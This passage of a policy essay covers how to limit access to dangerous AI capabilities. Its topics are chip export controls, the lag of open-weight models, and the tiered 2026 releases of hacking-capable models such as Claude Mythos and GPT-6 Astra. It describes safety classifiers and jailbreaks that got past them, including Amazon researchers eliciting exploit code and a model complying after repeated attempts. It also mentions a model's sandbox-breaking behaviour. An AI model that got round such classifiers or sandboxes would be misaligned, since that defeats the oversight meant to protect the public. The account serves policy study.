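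She distinguishes between limits on the frontier and limits on a fixed capability. Training a frontier model takes a cluster that may contain hundreds of thousands of the newest chips, and few organisations can build one, so governments can keep track of these clusters. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, may need a cluster of that size when it first appears, but soon needs much less computing power. A limit on it must therefore cover smaller and smaller machines, eventually including ordinary gaming computers. Preventing misuse requires limits on fixed capabilities, because a model that can help someone make smallpox is just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

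Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives two reasons why the cost of reaching a fixed AI capability falls. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a factor of 3.8 each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years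 later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of 3.2 each year.

These examples are old, and Mosaic was selling training services. The rate for current models is much less certain, partly because developers rarely publish what they spend. It therefore makes sense to try some faster rates too. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor g every year, it takes

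log k / log g

years to fall by a factor k. For a capability that costs $100 million when it first appears, this gives:

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| sixfold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| sixteenfold | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The formula also shows how much time a chip control can gain. If controls make computing four times as expensive for a terrorist group, the group has to wait for the cost to fall fourfold before it can afford the capability. That takes about 15 months at the threefold rate, nine months at the sixfold rate and six months at the sixteenfold rate.

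The control affects a company competing at the frontier differently. If the company has the same budget as its rival but always pays four times as much for computing, it stays about equally far behind for as long as the control lasts, because both benefit from the same advances. The same control can therefore keep a country behind in a race indefinitely while only briefly delaying a terrorist who needs one particular capability.

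The largest investors, who usually reach a new capability first, have been raising their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. Governments can therefore learn about many dangers by watching a few companies. These companies may also be able to use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that this may not work in biology, where attackers may have a large advantage. A lead also matters less once a model is good enough for the task. If last year's model already gives a novice all the advice he can use, being a year behind does not make him less dangerous.

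### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests helping power companies and other critical infrastructure operators improve their security, screening DNA orders, and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

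She still supports limiting access by keeping new models private for months or years, because this lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting preparations begin earlier. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said that its research tool was "on the cusp" of doing so. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found no clear benefit for novices using the models of mid-2025. If her warning was early, people have more time to prepare, provided that governments don't lose interest before the danger arrives.

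Toner allows two exceptions. The buffers may be too short to be much use if AI advances so fast that several new threats appear within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also does not apply her argument to loss of control. People have often adapted to new tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. In the April 2025 version of their paper, however, they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say that it gives governments time to make society more resilient, which is close to her own view. Toner still disagrees with them about how far controls should reach. They want to track every high-end AI chip, whereas she thinks export controls are useless against someone with eight of those chips in a basement.

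### How far behind are the open models?

The length of the buffer depends heavily on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers estimate how far these models trail closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well and comparing release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI lists several estimates of its own in *Open-weight models*.

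| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and allowed five attempts at each. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so these results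 do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

It is hard to say whether the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but also that two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. It did not claim that open models would soon make similar jumps. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder, it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's October estimate uses different tests from AISI's, so comparing the two can't show a trend.

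All these lags are far shorter than the times in the cost example, and falling costs cannot explain most of the difference. In four months, the cost of a given capability falls by about 30% at the threefold rate and 60% at the sixteenfold rate, so a developer four months behind would still have to spend a large part of what the leader spent, unless it found a shortcut. The lag is short mainly because well-funded companies follow closely behind the leaders and then publish the weights of their own models.

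One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor and doesn't show how much the copying helped. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking. This would make sense if closed models refuse the most dangerous requests, because the developer would then have no answers to those requests to train on.

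An attacker who uses a published model doesn't have to pay to train one. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. The same attempt cost roughly $85 with the two closed models used for comparison. The largest open models still need expensive hardware, but attackers can rent it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

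A few months are enough to warn people but not to develop a vaccine or rebuild the computer systems of a power grid. WannaCry showed that two months can be too short even to install a finished patch. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can read changes to Firefox's code, so a fix reveals where the flaw is. Software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update, but the case shows that attackers can use the defenders' own work during the buffer.

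The buffer can begin before a model's release because developers test models internally and can warn others about what they find. It can also last longer than the measured lag if attackers are slow to use new tools. But for hacking, defenders should probably plan on months rather than years.

### Chip controls since 2022

The largest attempt to limit access to AI began on 7 October 2022, when the United States started requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia, the dominant maker, responded with a version for China that computed as fast as the original but exchanged data a third more slowly. A year later officials changed the thresholds to cover that chip too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes much more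 slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running a model than to training one.

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rules allowed licences case by case and limited sales to China to half the number sold to American customers. Chinese officials reportedly held up early shipments because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

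These changes have made it hard to tell what the limit is for. If computing power in Chinese hands is dangerous, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it safer. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and leave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, with less money to improve its own chips. That may be true, but the same argument would justify selling China almost any chip.

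The Biden administration had tried to extend the controls to the whole world. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, set caps for most other countries, and kept China and Russia out. It required licences, for the first time, to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, starting with those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

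The diffusion rule exempted open-weight models, just as export law exempts published research. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Officials had in effect adopted the lower limit that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers, the level a hostile government can reach anyway. But the control then depended on what companies anywhere in the world chose to publish, and it would have covered less the faster open models improved.

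Smuggling has been a problem throughout. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a single company had obtained all 140,000, it would have had enough for one of the largest clusters of the time. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also trained models legally by renting time in foreign data centres.

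### Did the controls slow China?

Some of the best evidence that the controls have slowed China comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Restrictions on chip-making equipment are probably an important reason for the shortfall. Chinese companies have not been able to buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, and no Chinese company is known to make comparable ones in quantity.

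There is also good evidence that the controls encouraged substitutes. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of the chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market, and said the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Its engineers rearranged the computation to get around the slow links between chips. In May 2024 China created a state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the controls. In January 2026 Z.ai, which the United States had barred from buying American technology without a licence, said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips.

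Some of this would have happened without the controls, because the Chinese government had wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and companies everywhere try to save computing power. The controls could also speed up the development of substitutes and still leave China worse off for years, if the substitutes remain slower or scarcer than the chips it could have bought.

The lags in the table don't show how much difference the controls have made. They compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, although the leading open models have recently been mostly Chinese. Without the controls, China might have been level with the frontier, or it might still have been four months behind. The controls have probably limited how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many people can use those models at once. They have evidently not stopped Chinese companies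 from publishing models that would have been at the frontier of hacking half a year earlier. The controls may be worthwhile as a limit on a rival state, but they have done much less to keep a given capability from everyone else.

### An input like uranium?

Whether any chip control can do better depends partly on how much chips resemble uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that they don't, because suppliers can't withhold any AI input as completely as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. A developer without the best chips can use more of the second-best, improve its algorithms or start from someone else's open model. The commentary concludes that export controls give a country a limited time, and that governments should ask how to use it.

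It also argues that AI becomes useful gradually, so there is no equivalent of the first bomb at which to set a limit. This is right for AI in general, but some harmful uses may have something like a threshold, such as the point at which a model gives a novice enough help to produce a virus. Nobody can say in advance how much compute it takes to reach that point.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip each depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a small group of governments would have to cooperate.

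Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Governments would first give each top-end chip an identity number and record every transfer, relying initially on reports from as few as six large companies. They would then hold owners responsible for missing chips and carry out random audits. Later chips would have built-in features that verify their location or shut them down without regular authorisation. Members would also refuse to sell large numbers of top-end chips to any country that did not meet the safety standards of a new international AI agency. The agreement limits access to chips in order to enforce rules on training, which would bar members from using their chips for excessively risky models.

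The threat of being cut off would be strong because chips become outdated quickly. Iran's enriched uranium will be as useful in ten years as it is now, but a company that stops receiving new chips soon falls behind the frontier. Its old chips can still run any model they could run before, though, and better algorithms let them train more capable ones each year. Belfield and the AI Frontiers commentary can therefore both be right. Suppliers can exclude a country from the frontier, at least for now, but they can't take away a capability that older chips already support.

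Belfield said that his proposals would make less sense if algorithms improved greatly or if more compute stopped producing better models. He also expected the agreement to draw the same complaints of inequality as the NPT. He thought it might antagonise China, but argued that it would at least offer China a way to buy advanced chips again, which the existing controls did not. In 2024 he considered smuggling relatively small, but the later estimate for that year casts some doubt on this.

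The governments that supply and buy these chips have since begun to organise. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American initiative of December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. VOA reports that the signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could endanger national security. According to the official statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they also plan five working groups, including one on security and one on cooperation in supplying chips and related technology.

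The membership is useful for enforcement because it now includes Singapore and the Emirates. Hendrycks and colleagues had used Singapore as their example of a place from which chips might be sent on to China, and Belfield had expected the Emirates to resent limits on their imports. But the first ten signatories did not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

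The declaration is so far closer to a suppliers' club than to Belfield's agreement. Its stated purpose is to protect supply chains, whereas he would make the sale of chips depend on how safely a country develops AI. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described the declaration as an attempt to blockade the AI supply chain. China can also retaliate by withholding materials that the suppliers need, which makes an access limit harder to sustain. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 in response to the chip controls, and it makes about 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*.

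### Publishing the weights

Chip controls can slow the training of a dangerous model, but they do little once someone has published it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could restrict two of Anthropic's closed models by sending the company a letter, but no company can switch off the copies of an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Two plausible chokepoints are advanced chips and access to closed models that others might copy, both of which come before publication.

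Safeguards inside a published model are weak because users can remove them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after a few more attempts. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that users can even damage a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further for a harmless purpose.

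Open models also have advantages, which AISI sets out alongside the risks. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Users don't have to fear that the supplier will change or withdraw the model, and safety researchers can study its inner workings. Open models also reduce the power of the few companies that own the best closed ones. This answers one of the main worries about access limits, that the favoured holders may abuse their position.

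Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the fair test of an open model is its marginal risk, meaning how much harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. That is the right test for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the best one already published, each small step can look harmless while the total risk rises year after year. It would be better to compare a new model with the defences that exist at the time, as Toner's approach implies.

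Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that developers decide case by case, publishing a model's weights only if they can show that the risks are manageable. They could offer more limited access to other models. But if one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a comparable one a few months later, and no common standard prevents this. A tiered system would need the agreement of most developers near the frontier, including those in China. American and Chinese officials have planned talks on the misuse of AI, according to VOA, but the ban on open-weight AI virologists that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed has not been adopted.

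Developers may be able to release open-weight models that lack the most dangerous knowledge. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI reported that they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training a set of small models. The models did about as well on other subjects, and they still lacked the removed knowledge after substantial further training on the missing material. Such filtering puts a ceiling on one capability for everyone who downloads the model. However, the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for frontier models. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking, because attackers need mostly the same skills as good programmers.

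## The restricted release of powerful AI models in 2026

A company can decide who uses an AI model that it keeps on its own computers, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. For years the leading AI laboratories sold access to their best models to almost anyone who would pay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public because the model was too good at hacking.

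### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at programming and reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

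AISI tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

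With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance, though the second test showed a difference in the same direction. Even the lower rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But setting off alarms had no consequences on these undefended networks, while in a real company the first failed attempt might alert someone.

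Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would take less care, and wanted the partners to fix their software first. This was an adaptation buffer in Toner's sense, planned by the developer itself.

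On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

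### How tiered access works

On 9 June Anthropic released the next version of the model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards.

The main safeguard in Fable is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. Finding a security flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. As a result, a user who gets past the classifiers with a trick, called a jailbreak, may only get an answer to one of these probably harmless requests.

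The margin annoys customers, and Anthropic has been narrowing it. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, but outsiders will find that claim hard to check.

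Organisations that want fewer restrictions have to apply and show that they do legitimate security or biology work. Since October, Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers of access for different kinds of work. By default, Mythos customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Some customers get the model's results but cannot give it instructions. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious customer therefore cannot ask the model for an attack. The list of flaws could still help an attacker who had stolen the code, but customers get much less of the model's capability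 this way than through direct access.

Tiered access limits both who holds a dangerous capability and how far it goes. The public version restricts hacking and biology capabilities for all users, and only selected users can access the version without those restrictions. Both limits would fail if somebody stole the weights, as somebody stole EternalBlue from the NSA, because the thief could run the model without any classifiers.

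### The June directive

While Anthropic was choosing its partners, the US government was deciding on its own role. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. He signed it on 2 June, after officials cut the proposed government review period for new models from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

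The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could then volunteer such models for review before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government would see them before any other outside partner. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

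Ten days later the government restricted two models under export control law. On the evening of Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

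Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An access limit aimed at foreigners therefore shut out Americans too, much as the export rules of the 1990s had left many Americans with weak encryption.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). RUSI reports that the government cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and a flaw in the safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Amazon researchers had reported the flaw after their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

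Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it later gave the same exploit task to eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all eight succeeded. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

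If Anthropic's tests were right, the directive took almost nothing away from attackers. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and officials could not be sure that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow, so a short suspension while they found out might have been reasonable. But limiting the suspension to foreign nationals made little sense as a response to a jailbreak. Under the letter's terms, any American could have kept using Fable 5 without vetting, while approved security teams in allied countries and some of the engineers who maintain the safeguards could not.

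On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Four days later officials lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to those organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed the company's other partners at home and abroad.

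Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any power to approve models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. The review was still officially voluntary, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight would probably have found it hard to refuse.

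### Reactions abroad

The day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open model that AISI later found to be a few months behind the frontier in hacking. Z.ai advertised that anyone could download the model and run it anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, the next day. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk.

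*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three as responses to American policy. That can be true only of the marketing and perhaps the timing, because a large model takes more than a day to train and test. The move to Chinese open models had also begun much earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, their share of traffic was below 2% in late 2024 and had reached about 61% among the top models in 2026.

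The directive did give foreign customers a new reason to want an alternative. Indian companies had been mixing American and Chinese models according to price and quality. Thomas Vallianeth, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Business Standard that access to models had become a supply-chain risk. He advised companies to buy from several countries, run open models on their own machines and write contracts that allow for political disruption. India also wants its own models, and Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said the episode had turned this long-term ambition into an urgent matter of resilience. The risk is real, though some of the advisers and executives describing it would profit from the change.

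National models can still depend on foreign developers. The models of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's Qwen, so their future versions depend on Alibaba continuing to publish Qwen's weights. That looked less certain in July, when the Chinese government was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones.

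In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing the danger of non-state actors attacking critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exporters would need a licence for the core technology of two groups of models: those with at least two trillion parameters that were trained on data important to national security, and those that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export.

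The first of these thresholds will become outdated as models grow, just as the American limits on computer speed did. The second adjusts automatically because it is based on a top-ten ranking. But a model that drops to 11th place escapes it without becoming any less dangerous.

The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some other open-source exports. How much it restricts will depend on how officials handle new open-weight releases. Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models were nearing the point where they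 could do real harm. The companies may be acting on that worry, preparing for the new rules, or both.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced the same decision over GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, about a month after a safety pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

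On 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI announced a version specially trained for security research. It is also rated Critical. At first only some customers in the company's tier for authorised hacking work could use it, but OpenAI planned to extend it to everyone approved for that tier within weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that automated requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions match the customer's permissions.

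Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. In April the company had picked about 50 partners, but by November any organisation doing useful security or biomedical work could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price had also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model.

Access is therefore widening while the models get stronger. On 1 December AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a new simulated network whose design had passed a security review and in which the testers had deliberately left no way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both took it over with their hacking safeguards switched off. Anyone with an ordinary subscription can now use Astra with the safeguards on, so preventing subscribers from using it for such attacks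 depends largely on how well the safeguards work.

### Did defenders use the head start?

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Finding flaws turned out to be much easier than fixing them. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The figures for serious flaws were:

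| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic had sent some of the reported flaws to the projects unchecked, at the projects' request. Only about 14% of the reported flaws had been patched. Anthropic expected many more patches because most reports were recent, and it had probably missed some unannounced ones. But several volunteers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source projects with repairs. OpenAI included proposed patches when it reported 304 critical flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber, which should save the volunteers some work.

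Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how long the benefit lasts. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in November that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But he also said that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as much as the version before it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as highly serious.

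A year of repairs had evidently made the browser harder to attack with April's models, but newer models found flaws that April's had missed. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation of models, unless the flaws run out. That could eventually happen in a single program, which has a finite number of flaws, but developers keep adding code that may contain more.

Nobody has shown that the head start reduced attacks. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. There might have been more attacks without the repairs, but prevented attacks leave no record. There is good evidence that large companies used the head start, but much weaker evidence that volunteers and the many organisations that install updates late did.

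### Who chooses the holders

So far the laboratories have made most of the decisions about who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security business, alongside talent and data. Two of Anthropic's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller rivals had to wait. Amazon and Google, also in the first group, have invested in Anthropic. Including all four made sense because so many people depend on their products, but a company that both sells access and decides who gets it will face suspicion about its motives.

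A laboratory knows its own model best and can close an account within minutes, but it knows less than a government about who the attackers are. Intelligence agencies know a good deal about foreign hackers, and voters can remove an administration that abuses its power. The June directive showed the weaknesses of leaving the choice to a government. One government decided for users all over the world, without publishing its evidence, and used nationality as a substitute for trustworthiness.

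The NSA, which kept the EternalBlue flaw for its own use, is one of the agencies that set the secret threshold for review. An agency with early access to a new model could use it to find such flaws before defenders do. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but neither the clearinghouse nor the review guarantees that the agency will report the flaws it finds.

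RUSI, a British defence think tank, wants the industry to develop shared standards for who gets access, how and when. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like its own. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed ratings are based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, and an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown. The scale would be more convincing if the companies were not writing it for their own models.

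Biology offers precedents for letting a third party choose who gets access. Millett's organisation decides which researchers may see the sensitive data on redesigned toxins, and a WHO committee approves each project that uses live smallpox virus. Those bodies deal with few applicants, whereas Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced security tools. A shared body could hardly examine them all, but it could set the criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants, and audit the AI laboratories' decisions.

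### Protection and power

The main argument for limiting a model to a small circle of users is that a smaller group is likely to include fewer dangerous people. At an illustrative rate of one dangerous person in 100,000, an unrestricted Mythos with 100 million users would have about 1,000 dangerous users. If 200 organisations each gave it to 50 employees, the expected number would be 0.1, even without any vetting. The difference is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the rate were far off.

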